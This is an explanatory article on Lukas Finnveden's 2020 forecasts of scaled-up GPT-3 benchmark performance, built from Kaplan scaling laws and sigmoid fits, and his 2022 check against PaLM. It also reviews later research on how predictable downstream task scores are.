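# Lukas Finnveden's 2022 check of his GPT-N benchmark forecasts against PaLM

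## How the 2020 forecast was built from GPT-3's results

In late 2020, the researcher Lukas Finnveden estimated how fast larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, would improve on a set of standard tests. Google announced a larger model, PaLM, on 4 April 2022, in Narang and Chowdhery's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (2022). Two days later, in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong, Finnveden added PaLM's scores to his graph and reported that the average was almost exactly on the forecast, with some groups of tests above it and others below.

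The significance of that match depends on how Finnveden drew the forecast, which required many judgement calls. He explained them in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020).

### Loss, compute and scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its cross-entropy loss, or just loss, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 1.8 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 17%. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. The reducible loss is the part of the loss that a better model could remove.

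Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated that training takes roughly six FLOP per token for each parameter, or adjustable number, in the model. Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens therefore took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

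The same OpenAI team measured how loss changes as models grow. Loss falls as a power law in model size, in dataset size and in compute. Doubling the number of parameters lowers it by about 5%, whatever the starting size, as long as data is plentiful. Formulas of this kind, called scaling laws, are fitted to measurements. Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theory of why the laws hold, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the question as open.

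Finnveden wanted to predict scores on tasks such as translation and arithmetic, but a scaling law predicts loss. He also needed a way to predict scores from loss, which he found in GPT-3's published results.

### GPT-3's eight models and the eleven categories

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the largest of which is GPT-3. They trained each model on 300 billion tokens and tested all eight on the same benchmarks, which made a trend line possible.

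OpenAI did not train the models further for any benchmark. In few-shot testing, the prompt contains worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 paper, followed by a new question. One-shot testing allows one example, and zero-shot testing allows none. Finnveden used the few-shot scores.

The paper sorts its tests into nine groups. Finnveden used eleven categories because he counted separately three kinds of specially built task (arithmetic, unscrambling words and SAT analogies).

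| Category | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Cloze and completion | Supply the last word of a passage, or choose its ending |
| Question answering | Answer factual questions from memory |
| Translation | Translate between English and French, German or Romanian |
| Winograd | Work out which word a pronoun refers to |
| Common sense reasoning | Answer questions about everyday facts and physical objects |
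| Reading comprehension | Answer questions about a given paragraph |
| SuperGLUE | Pass a standard suite of eight language tests |
| SAT analogies | Pick the pair of words with the same relation as a given pair |
| Arithmetic | Add, subtract and multiply small numbers |
| Scramble | Recover a word from jumbled or padded letters |
| ANLI | Judge whether a statement is consistent with a description |

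People wrote the questions in ANLI (Adversarial Natural Language Inference) over three rounds, each time trying to fool a model trained on the questions from earlier rounds.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Raw scores on different benchmarks don't compare well. Guessing gets 25% on a test with four options and nothing at all on five-digit addition. Finnveden rescaled each score so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is the best achievable result:

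normalised performance = (score − random score) / (maximum score − random score)

For the random score, Finnveden used the result of either guessing blindly or always giving the most common answer. He estimated the maximum more roughly, assuming a ceiling about 5% above human performance where the GPT-3 paper reported it. On HellaSwag, a four-option test of choosing how a story or a set of instructions continues, people get 95.6%, so the ceiling is about 100%. GPT-3's few-shot score of 79.3% then becomes (79.3 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 0.72. For translation, usually scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, he couldn't find a good figure for the maximum and guessed 55.

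Finnveden then averaged the results within each category and gave the eleven categories equal weight. OpenAI had instead averaged over all benchmarks at once in a summary graph, which Brown and colleagues warned against treating as a rigorous measure. That graph bends upward at the largest model, GPT-3. Finnveden traced much of the bend to arithmetic, which has 10 benchmarks, compared with a mean of about 4.5 per category. Arithmetic would therefore carry about a fifth of the weight in a plain average, and it is the category where scores rose most between the second-largest model and GPT-3. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition right about half the time and failed at nearly all harder arithmetic. GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition and 80% on three-digit. When arithmetic is only one eleventh of the average, most of the bend disappears.

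He called equal weighting "hardly ideal". It gives SuperGLUE, which has eight tests, the same weight as one unusual set of SAT analogies. Any statement that a later model is on trend "on average" depends on this weighting.

### Why loss and not model size

Finnveden thought that plotting performance against model size, as OpenAI did, would give the wrong slope. Every model trained on 300 billion tokens, so the smallest had 2,400 tokens per parameter and GPT-3 had fewer than two. The small models had far more data than was efficient and performed disproportionately well for their size, while GPT-3 barely had enough. A line through these points is too flat, so extending it would underestimate how much bigger models gain when their developers balance size against data.

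Finnveden put loss on the horizontal axis, reading each model's value off a graph in the GPT-3 paper. This assumes that two models with the same loss should do about equally well on the benchmarks, even if one is small and trained for long and the other is large and trained briefly. He called this assumption crucial but was comfortable with it, and expected small deviations on single benchmarks to average out. He did not assume that the benchmark categories improve at equal rates.

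The axis shows the logarithm of the loss. Under a power law, this is linear in the logarithms of size, data and compute, so equal distances along the axis represent equal multiples of compute. The axis can therefore also be labelled with parameters, tokens and FLOP without changing the curves.

Plotted this way, most categories seemed to Finnveden to improve roughly linearly and at similar rates, starting and ending at similar levels. This is partly because researchers pick benchmarks that are neither hopeless nor trivial for the models of the day. The exceptions were arithmetic, scramble and ANLI, where the smaller models scored near zero or near chance and improvement came late.

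### Lines and sigmoids

Finnveden expected each score to follow some S-shaped curve, starting at the level of guessing, rising quickly as the model picks up useful heuristics, and then slowly approaching a ceiling. One can't tell from noisy data where such a curve will bend until there are many points beyond the bend, and he had eight points per benchmark, most of them before it. He therefore fitted two simple shapes.

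One of Finnveden's extrapolations was a straight line. He thought straight lines would be too optimistic about scores above 90%, because progress should slow before reaching that level, but he would not have been shocked if they held up to 90%.

The other was a sigmoid running from 0 to 1 with its steepest point at 0.5. With those values fixed, only the steepness and the position along the axis had to be fitted, so it had two free parameters, as a line does. Its shape was assumed rather than inferred from the data. Sigmoids were his median guess. He thought they were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic, because the observed scores still looked straight and a sigmoid starts bending soon after the halfway mark. He described this as speculation that could go either way.

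Finnveden did not fit straight lines to the results for arithmetic, scramble or ANLI, which clearly did not follow one. He left only ANLI out of the sigmoid fits. Brown and colleagues had found that every model smaller than GPT-3 scored almost exactly 33% on ANLI, the same as guessing, and that GPT-3 itself was just starting to do better, on the third round of questions. A single result above chance gives very little information about the shape of a curve. He kept all three categories in the overall average.

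Finnveden saw the sudden jumps in arithmetic and scramble mostly as a sign that the tasks are narrow, so a model that learns the trick can apply it every time. On a broad range of tasks, GPT-3 performed about as well as the smaller models' results would have suggested. He took this as a reason to expect fewer big surprises from scaling alone and to doubt that progress would suddenly stop.

### From loss to parameters, tokens and compute

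The curves give a score for any loss. To say what a given loss would cost, Finnveden had two laws to choose from, both in the Kaplan paper. One predicts loss from compute alone, assuming unlimited data and the best possible model size. The other predicts it from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD

The first term in the brackets represents the loss from limited model size, and the second represents the loss from limited data. With unlimited data, the second term is zero and the loss follows a power law in model size. Finnveden took the constants αN = 0.076, αD = 0.103, Nc = 6.4 × 10¹³ parameters and Dc = 1.8 × 10¹³ tokens from page 11 of the paper.

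The two laws contradict each other at large scale, as Kaplan and colleagues had pointed out. The compute-only law seems the natural choice for a question about compute, and Finnveden agreed that one would intuitively expect it to do better. But it implies that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice the data. If data grows that slowly, the law eventually predicts a lower loss than is possible with so few tokens. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the contradiction appears near a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten.

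The best explanation Finnveden knew of is that larger models learn more from each reading of a text. Small models need several passes over their data, but the number of passes falls as models grow, and the compute-only law reflects the resulting reduction in compute. That reduction has to end once a single pass is enough, because a model must read a token at least once to learn from it. Beyond that point, the compute required is 6 × N × D, with N and D taken from the two-variable law. Finnveden used the two-variable law because most of what he wanted to forecast was in this range.

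Many combinations of N and D give the same loss. Finnveden picked the cheapest, the one that minimises 6 × N × D, which makes the data grow as N^0.74. Putting this back into the formula and solving for size and data gives

N ≈ 1.35 × 10¹⁴ / L^13.2 and D ≈ 4.24 × 10¹³ / L^9.71

The page-11 constants reproduce these numbers. Multiplying model size by the amount of data and by six gives about 3.4 × 10²⁸ / L^22.9 FLOP, where L is the loss. Ten times more compute lowers the loss by a little under 10%, and is enough to train a model nearly four times larger on between two and three times the data.

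For a loss of 1.8, roughly GPT-3's, the formulas give just under 60 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens and 5 × 10²² FLOP. OpenAI used six times that much compute. Finnveden attributed the gap to GPT-3 still being small enough to need several passes over its data. He also used the factor of six as a rough limit on how far the method might underestimate the compute needed for larger models. The Kaplan paper contains a second, slightly different set of constants, which raises his compute estimates by a factor of two to five. He called that a lower bound on the uncertainty. Such errors are tolerable in a forecast stated in whole orders of magnitude, but they are large enough to matter when judging whether a single model is slightly above or below a curve.

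### The forecasts

Finnveden's main forecast was the amount of compute at which a scaled-up GPT-3 would come close to the maximum on these benchmarks. The table's baseline is the 3 × 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI used for GPT-3. The costs are based on his assumption of 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

| Compute relative to GPT-3 | FLOP | Would performance be close to optimal? | Cost at 2020 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
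| 100 times | 3 × 10²⁵ | He would be somewhat surprised | about $130 million |
| 1,000 times | 3 × 10²⁶ | Roughly the least it would take | about $1 billion |
| 10,000 times | 3 × 10²⁷ | It might be | about $13 billion |
| 100,000 to 1 million times | 3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | More likely than not | $100 billion to $1 trillion |

The last row is his central estimate, and it assumes that developers scale naively, with 2020 methods and hardware. He thought better software, offset by possible bottlenecks such as a shortage of data, might lower the cost by about one order of magnitude, to between $10 billion and $100 billion. Cheaper hardware over the following five to ten years might lower it further, to between $1 billion and $10 billion. The curves on the graph include neither reduction. This matters when placing a later model on them, because Finnveden also wrote that he would not be surprised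 if algorithmic progress (better methods that reach the same performance with less compute) made training 10 to 100 times more efficient within five years.

Finnveden discussed data at greater length than any other bottleneck. He estimated that Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web text, held a little over a trillion tokens. He thought developers could get at least ten times as much by drawing on more of the web, digitised books, video or private data such as email. At the compute in the last row of the table, his formula requires still more, roughly 40 to 110 trillion tokens. He allowed for this by saying that switching to less useful data might make training up to ten times more expensive.

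The forecast is easiest to score at its lower end. If a model with less than 100 times GPT-3's compute, and without much better methods, had achieved near-maximum results across these categories, that would have clearly counted against the forecast. The upper end is harder to score because Finnveden didn't define "close to optimal" with a number, and the maximum for each benchmark is partly his own guess.

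### Short tasks and Cotra's timelines report

Finnveden cared about these benchmarks as evidence about when AI would transform the economy. He thought that a model that scored close to the maximum on all of them, given at most 100 examples for each, could quite easily be adapted to short, routine work such as customer service, scheduling, copy-editing, finding citations or writing simple code. He did not think such a model would be enough to automate most human work.

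Finnveden also wanted to compare his result with a draft report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra's central model estimates how many parameters a neural network would need to match a human at a task, then uses scaling laws to estimate how much compute it would take to train. That amount depends on the task's horizon length, which is how much data the network must process before it is clear whether a change to the network has helped. The horizon is a single token for predicting text, but might be days' worth of experience for learning a new skill. In Cotra's model, both tasks need about the same number of parameters, but the one with the longer horizon takes more compute to train.

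If that is right, the size at which a language model masters short language tasks is also an estimate of the size needed for long ones. Finnveden's central forecast was roughly 130 to 480 trillion parameters. He found this close to Cotra's median, which she had estimated differently, starting from the computing power of the human brain. He took the agreement as some evidence that her median was about right. It can't have been strong evidence, because her 80% interval ran from 3 × 10¹¹ parameters, not far above GPT-3's size, to 10¹⁸. Finnveden was also unsure whether horizon length is a coherent idea.

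## Adding PaLM to the graph

PaLM (Pathways Language Model) has 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. Google trained it on 780 billion tokens, 2.6 times GPT-3's total. Training used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times GPT-3's compute.

Narang and Chowdhery reported that PaLM had better few-shot scores than earlier large models, including GPT-3, on 28 of 29 widely used English tasks. One would expect a much larger model to beat its predecessors on most tasks. Finnveden asked whether the scores had risen as much as his curves predicted, which is a harder test because a model can beat every earlier model and still fall short of the forecast.

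The 29 tasks fall into seven groups, which match seven of Finnveden's eleven categories. This overlap made the check possible.

### Inferring PaLM's loss

Finnveden fitted the curves only to GPT-3's results. He chose sigmoids and equal weights for the categories in 2020, before Google announced PaLM. PaLM's scores therefore didn't influence the curves, so comparing the two tests the forecast. If he had refitted the curves to include PaLM, they would have moved towards its scores, and a close match would have been much weaker evidence for the forecast.

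He marked PaLM's results as crosses. The height of each cross is PaLM's normalised score, but its horizontal position depends on PaLM's loss, which Google didn't report. Finnveden inferred it from the number of parameters and tokens, using the Kaplan scaling laws. The post doesn't state the resulting number, but it is easy to work out from the two-variable formula:

- The size term is (6.4 × 10¹³ / 5.4 × 10¹¹)^0.738, or about 33.9.
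- The data term is 1.8 × 10¹³ / 7.8 × 10¹¹, or about 23.1.
- The sum is 57.0, and raising it to the power 0.103 gives a loss of about 1.52.

The same calculation for GPT-3 gives terms of 77.8 and 60, and a loss of about 1.66.

Finnveden remarked that the balance between PaLM's parameters and data was very similar to the optimum under OpenAI's scaling laws. For any given loss, compute is lowest when the size term makes up about 58% of the sum of the two terms, and for PaLM it makes up about 59%. The optimum for a model with 540 billion parameters is about 720 billion tokens, and Google used 780 billion.

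The inferred figure of 1.52 is better understood as the loss OpenAI's formula predicts for a model of PaLM's size, trained on the same amount of data with OpenAI's methods. Google would have measured a different loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the constants in their formula depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens. Google used a different vocabulary, in which every digit is a separate token, and 22% of PaLM's training text was not in English. The check therefore tests whether a model of this size, trained on this much data, got the scores that the combined assumptions implied. It can't test whether PaLM's loss followed the scaling law, because Finnveden used the law to place PaLM on the graph.

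### Why PaLM looks so far from GPT-3

Finnveden warned readers that the spacing of the points does not reflect the differences in compute. PaLM appears much further from GPT-3 than GPT-3 does from the next smaller model, which has 13 billion parameters. But GPT-3 took about 13 times as much compute as that model, while PaLM took only eight times as much as GPT-3.

This is because the graph mixes two kinds of loss. Finnveden plotted GPT-3 and its smaller versions by their measured loss, which for GPT-3 was somewhat worse than the scaling laws predicted.

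| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss from the formula | Loss used on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-billion-parameter model | 2 × 10²² | 1.93 | measured |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 1.66 | measured, about 1.8 |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.52 | inferred, about 1.52 |

GPT-3's position on the graph corresponds to only 5 × 10²² FLOP, while PaLM's corresponds almost exactly to the compute Google used to train it. On the graph, PaLM therefore appears to have used 50 times as much compute as GPT-3, when it used eight times as much.

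This affects the verdicts as well as the look of the graph. Suppose PaLM's loss, measured on the same text as GPT-3's, had also been about 8% worse than the formula predicts. The loss would then be about 1.65, and the crosses would move nearly halfway back towards GPT-3's points. The curves are lower there, so the same scores would look better against the forecast, and an average that had been on trend would be above it. Finnveden's caveat that two years of algorithmic progress should have helped PaLM has the opposite effect, making the result look below trend. Neither adjustment is small compared with the forecast errors he was trying to judge.

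### The results by category

In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, Finnveden read his verdicts off the graph and gave them in words. The table lists them with some of GPT-3's few-shot scores from Brown and colleagues, which show how much room for improvement each category had.

| Category | Examples of what it tests | GPT-3's scores | PaLM against the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences; which of two events is the cause of another | 71.8 on average | Above |
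| ANLI | Whether a description supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open | Close to chance, with some progress on the third round | Large gains, but not surprising |
| Common sense reasoning | How to find a small object lost on a carpet; school science questions | 82.8% on physical common sense (PIQA), 51.5% on the harder science questions (ARC) | On trend |
| Reading comprehension | Questions about a paragraph, some of which need arithmetic | From 36.5 (DROP) to 85.0 (CoQA) | On trend |
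| Cloze and completion | The missing last word of a passage; the right ending for a story | 86.4% (LAMBADA), 87.7% (StoryCloze), 79.3% (HellaSwag) | Below |
| Winograd | Which person "he" refers to in a sentence about two men | 88.6% on the original set, 77.7% on a harder one (Winogrande) | Below |
| Question answering | Trivia and other factual questions, answered from memory | 71.2% (TriviaQA), 41.5% (WebQuestions), 29.9% (Natural Questions) | Below |

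PaLM most clearly beat the forecast on SuperGLUE. On the graph, its SuperGLUE cross lies on the curve for cloze and completion, which Finnveden called "totally accidental", so a reader who matches crosses to the nearest line will get this category wrong.

One possible reason for the gain is that GPT-3 was bad at comparing two sentences, a weakness Brown and colleagues found in its SuperGLUE results. It scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, on deciding whether a word has the same meaning in both sentences, but above 90% on some other SuperGLUE tests. ANLI also requires comparing two pieces of text, so if larger models get better at this quite suddenly, scores in both categories would jump at about the same time. An average over SuperGLUE's eight tests would give little warning, because GPT-3's high scores on some tests would hide its lack of progress on others.

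Finnveden found the gains on ANLI impressive but "nothing too surprising" if scores follow something like a sigmoid. GPT-3 had only just risen above chance, which is where an S-shaped curve starts to steepen. However, it is hard to see what result would have been surprising.

Finnveden did not fit a curve to ANLI in 2020, and almost any gain short of a perfect score would have been consistent with his expectations, so the ANLI result is only weak evidence for or against his forecasts.

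The shortfalls in the three below-trend categories have no obvious common cause. GPT-3 was already close to human performance on the original Winograd set and on some of the completion tests, so a shortfall there might only mean that the last few points are hard to gain. That explanation doesn't work for question answering, because GPT-3 got fewer than a third of the Natural Questions right.

Finnveden gave no verdict on translation, arithmetic, scramble or SAT analogies. Arithmetic and scramble would have been an interesting test of the sigmoids, because GPT-3's scores had jumped most suddenly in those categories. Narang and Chowdhery reported that PaLM solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. That result can't be compared with GPT-3's scores on plain sums, because GSM8K consists of word problems and Google's prompts included worked reasoning steps.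 Finnveden also doesn't state in the text of his post how the overall average treats the four categories, so anyone repeating the check would need to make sure that the averages for GPT-3 and PaLM cover the same ones.

### How much the average match is worth

Finnveden described the average as "amusingly right-on-trend" and added that he wouldn't put much weight on it. An invented example shows why. Suppose a forecast gives 0.70 for each of four categories, and a new model gets these scores:

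| Category | Forecast | Result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.82 | +0.12 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.66 | −0.04 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.66 | −0.04 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.66 | −0.04 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

The average result matches the average forecast exactly, although every individual forecast is wrong, by 0.06 on average. The match also depends on how the categories are weighted. If category A counts double, the average result is 0.72, above the forecast, and if it counts half, the average is 0.68, below the forecast.

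PaLM's results have a similar pattern. Finnveden called his own weighting "totally arbitrary", and he gave SuperGLUE the same weight as Winograd although he considered SuperGLUE a much more robust benchmark. The three below-trend categories have eight tests in total, as many as SuperGLUE alone, but together they count three times as much when each category is weighted equally. If each test were weighted equally instead, they would count the same as SuperGLUE, and PaLM's average would probably be above the trend.

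Finnveden had expected deviations on single benchmarks to cancel out, and if they are just noise, the average is the best measure. But if SuperGLUE was above its curve because the curve had the wrong shape, and question answering was below for some unrelated reason, the misses cancelled by luck and there is no reason to expect that again. One new model per category isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

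The maximum scores are another weak point, since Finnveden partly guessed them. On Winogrande, people score 94% and guessing between two answers gets 50%. His rule of thumb puts the maximum at about 99%. If the remaining questions are in fact too ambiguous for anyone to answer reliably, a model that matches people exactly will get a normalised score of only (94 − 50) / (99 − 50), or 0.90. The sigmoid continues towards 1, so the model will eventually seem to fall below trend even though its score can't improve. If the maximum is set too low, a model can seem to rise above trend instead.

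Finnveden also thought that nearly solved benchmarks can provide only limited information. This follows from the shape of the sigmoid. A step along the horizontal axis that raises a score from 0.50 to 0.73 raises a score of 0.88 only to 0.95. Near the top, a large difference between models produces a small difference in scores, which noise or a slightly wrong ceiling can easily hide.

Finnveden expected newer and harder benchmarks to be more informative, and named two: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and BIG-bench, a collection of more than 150 varied tasks. Google had already tested PaLM on BIG-bench. Narang and Chowdhery found that PaLM's average performance on 58 of the tasks rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size, as it had for earlier models, with no sign of a plateau. This supports the general idea that performance improves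 steadily with scale, but it doesn't test Finnveden's curves, which were for other benchmarks and used loss instead of model size.

### The refitted curves and the commenters' reaction

A comment under the post contains two more graphs, one with straight lines and one with sigmoids, fitted to PaLM's results as well as GPT-3's. These are the better curves for forecasting the next model, because they use all the data and PaLM's points lie closest to the range being forecast. They aren't evidence that the 2020 forecast was right about PaLM, and testing them fairly would require another model. According to the comment, the curves still rely on the Kaplan scaling laws, and DeepMind's newer Chinchilla scaling laws would predict faster progress.

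Another commenter thought the match was unsurprising because Google had basically continued the scaling strategy from the Kaplan paper, so PaLM should continue the trend. A reply agreed, and added that the Kaplan laws were not wrong about what happens to models trained that way, although that way of training was not the most efficient.

I think

 this is right about the loss, but it explains only half of the match. A model that follows the recipe should get roughly the loss the formula predicts. Nothing in the recipe guarantees that a given loss will produce a given score on reading comprehension, or that a sigmoid drawn through eight earlier models will still hold for the ninth. SuperGLUE and question answering both departed from their curves even though Google had followed the recipe closely.

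The commenters' point limits how widely the result applies. GPT-3 and PaLM had nearly the same ratio of parameters to data, so adding PaLM couldn't test whether the curves also work for models with a very different ratio. The first commenter therefore wanted the graph to include Chinchilla, a DeepMind model that is much smaller than PaLM and was trained on far more data for its size.

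## Testing the assumptions about curves and loss

Finnveden's method works only if scores averaged over many tasks are predictable even where scores on single tasks are not, each score follows something close to his sigmoid, and two models with the same loss perform about equally well. Researchers have since produced evidence on all three conditions, mostly with other models and for other purposes.

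### Averages and single tasks

The average in Finnveden's graph can still be accurate when the crosses are scattered around their curves, as long as the errors cancel. It will be inaccurate if most crosses fall on the same side of their curves, which would happen if the estimate of the new model's loss were wrong. If seven categories are each off by about 0.05 at random, their average will typically be off by 0.05/√7, or about 0.02, but averaging doesn't shrink an error that all categories share.

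A month after Finnveden's post, Alyssa Vance (2022) asked in *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* whether performance on a task that had improved quickly from one model to the next would keep improving quickly. Google had trained PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. For each task, Vance used the gain from the smallest model to the middle one to predict the gain from the middle one to the largest. R² was 0.04, so the first gain accounted for 4% of the variation in the second. She got much the same result on 30 standard language tasks from the PaLM paper, on DeepMind's Gopher models, and on the step from Gopher to Chinchilla.

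This puzzled Vance. If some tasks are easy for language models and others hard, fast progress on a task should continue, and the two gains should be positively correlated. If the scores are mostly noise, the correlation should be negative, because a lucky score for the middle model, at 62 billion parameters, makes the first gain look too large and the second too small.

A little algebra shows how the two effects combine. Suppose each task has its own true gain, the same at both steps, and that these gains vary between tasks with variance τ². Suppose also that each measured score contains independent noise with variance σ². The correlation between the two gains is then

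(τ² − σ²) / (τ² + 2σ²)

The correlation is −0.5 when there is only noise, and zero when the signal and noise have equal variance. Vance ran a simulation of this kind with 60 tasks and concluded that the effects were unlikely to cancel so closely in one dataset after another. A commenter instead took the same near-zero correlations to mean that there is just enough signal to offset the noise.

Other commenters thought the method had hidden any pattern that existed. Many MMLU tasks have only about 100 questions. On a task that size, a model that can answer half the questions will typically score about five percentage points too high or too low by chance. The paper that introduced MMLU recommends looking at four broad subject areas instead of single tasks. Vance replied that very noisy data should have given her a negative correlation. She did find one among the smallest Gopher models, whose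 performance was close to random.

The writer Gwern objected to the use of percentages because a gain of ten points means something different near the ceiling than in the middle of the scale. Logits, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a score p, correct for this. In logits, going from 50% to 60% is a gain of 0.4, while going from 89% to 99% is a gain of 2.5. Vance reran the Gopher data with logits, and the correlation was still zero. But one commenter thought PaLM's gains were positively correlated, especially in logits, and another found that adjusting the logits for a realistic floor and ceiling improved the predictions a bit but left them "confusingly low".

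Gwern's other objection seems stronger. Vance had scores on dozens of tasks, but each comparison used only two or three models, so any peculiarity of one model affected every task. Gwern thought it reasonable, though very noisy, to plot loss against normalised performance for many models over several orders of magnitude, which is roughly what Finnveden did. Vance answered that tasks are natural units, since questions within a task resemble each other. That is a fair reason to count tasks separately, but it doesn't make up for the small number of models.

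The gain from PaLM's smallest model to its middle one could also be a poor guide to the gain from the middle one to the largest even without noise. Suppose every task follows a smooth S-shaped curve, but nobody knows in advance at what model size it will start to climb. The first gain then helps predict the second only if the middle model is partway up the curve. PaLM's sizes are about a factor of eight apart, so a task can go from unsolved to nearly solved within one or two steps. GPT-3's eight models are about a factor of 2.8 apart on average, so a curve fitted to their results is more likely to capture the rise.

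None of this contradicts Google's finding that PaLM's average over 58 BIG-bench tasks rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Vance's R² measures how well one can predict which tasks will gain more than others. It could be zero even if every step raised the average by the same amount. Suppose tasks gain 10 points per step on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a task's gain at one step is unrelated to its gain at the next. The gain on any single task is then almost unpredictable, but the average over 58 tasks will usually rise by 8 to 12 points.

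In two later results, average performance was also more predictable than performance on individual problems or tasks. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, recount that OpenAI extrapolated GPT-4's average results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute, though some individual problems went against the trend. They also cite a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, in which the logarithm of the average error was close to a straight line when plotted against loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined that study's 46 tasks individually and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18.

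The assumption holds up reasonably well for averages over dozens of tasks. It is less reliable for Finnveden's PaLM average, which covers about seven categories of unequal size. Some of the categories' errors probably also have a common cause. For example, SuperGLUE and ANLI both require comparing two pieces of text.

### The shape of the curve

Finnveden's sigmoid is symmetrical. It is steepest halfway between its floor and its ceiling, and a score approaches the ceiling at the same rate as it left the floor. If real curves are lopsided, crosses near the top of the graph will tend to fall on one side of their sigmoids, while those lower down may fit well.

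Ethan Caballero, a machine-learning researcher, raised this kind of objection in 2023 in a comment to Finnveden. Sigmoids don't extrapolate accurately, he argued, and Finnveden should use a broken neural scaling law, a formula that Caballero and three colleagues had proposed. It joins several power laws smoothly, so that a curve can change slope at one or more breaks. With a single break, the version Krajewski and colleagues used for a score Q and training compute C is

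Q = a + b C^(−c₀) × [1 + (C/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

The break is at compute d. Well below d, the distance from the limit a shrinks or grows as a power law with exponent c₀, and well above d the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The parameter f controls how gradual the change is.

Finnveden took the objection to mean that the speed at which models climb away from random guessing may be a poor predictor of how fast they approach the maximum. He found this plausible but thought his points were much too noisy to extrapolate from the last few. As a compromise, he suggested fitting a power law only to scores above about 50%. The parameter counts support his caution, since the formula above has six free parameters to fit to GPT-3's eight points per benchmark, while his sigmoid has two. Caballero replied by pointing to the fitting instructions in his paper, which don't change the number of data points.

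Krajewski and colleagues at Apple ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Eight of these also appear in the GPT-3 paper, including HellaSwag, LAMBADA, PIQA, Winogrande and TriviaQA. For the main test, they used 20 training tokens per parameter, fitted curves to runs of between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. That is similar to the eightfold increase in compute from GPT-3 to PaLM, although all of Apple's models were smaller than GPT-3.

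Their own proposal is simpler than the broken law:

−log Q = A / C^α

Here Q is the score after rescaling random guessing to zero, much as Finnveden did, and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this is also an S-shaped curve with two free parameters, but it is steepest at a score of about 0.37 instead of 0.5, and it approaches its maximum more slowly than it rises from zero.

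This difference affects forecasts. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 0.25 to 0.50 when compute grows by some factor. The table extends three curves through those two points, and each further step multiplies compute by the same factor.

| Compute | Straight line | Finnveden's sigmoid | Power law in log accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
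| Two steps | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Three steps | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Finnveden thought his sigmoids were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic. If Apple's formula describes the benchmarks better, the sigmoids are too optimistic near the top of the curve. That could help explain PaLM's shortfalls on the completion and Winograd tasks, where scores were already high.

Krajewski and colleagues compared their formula with the broken law and with two versions of a two-stage method. The two-stage method first predicts loss from compute and then predicts the score from loss, using either a straight line or a logistic curve, the same family as Finnveden's sigmoid but with an adjustable floor and ceiling. These are the average errors on the larger models:

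| Method | Mean absolute error, in percentage points | Mean relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Power law in log accuracy | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Broken law with one break | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Two-stage, straight line | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two-stage, logistic | 4.7 | 6.4% |

The broken law therefore did well, but its extra flexibility gave it no overall advantage. In a separate breakdown by benchmark, where the average errors were slightly larger (2.0 and 2.5 points), each of the two direct formulas was more accurate on six benchmarks. The broken law missed by 0.4 points on LAMBADA, against 2.6 for the other formula, and by 5.6 points on the easier ARC questions, against 1.9.

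The two-stage results raise more doubts about Finnveden's method, because it has the same structure. In the second stage, accuracy followed loss and similar measures closely, with R² above 0.95 for most of them. But according to Krajewski and colleagues, small errors in predicted loss become larger errors in predicted accuracy. Even with one team's models, one training recipe and one mixture of data, the two-stage predictions missed by between four and five points on average. Misses of that size on Finnveden's graph need no special explanation, particularly as he was comparing models from two companies.

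None of the four methods exactly matches Finnveden's, and the Apple study's method favours regular curves. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their power law only to scores at least five points above chance, because weaker results were too erratic. They found extrapolation unreliable below a certain amount of compute, which varied by task. Finnveden had left ANLI out of his fits for much the same reason.

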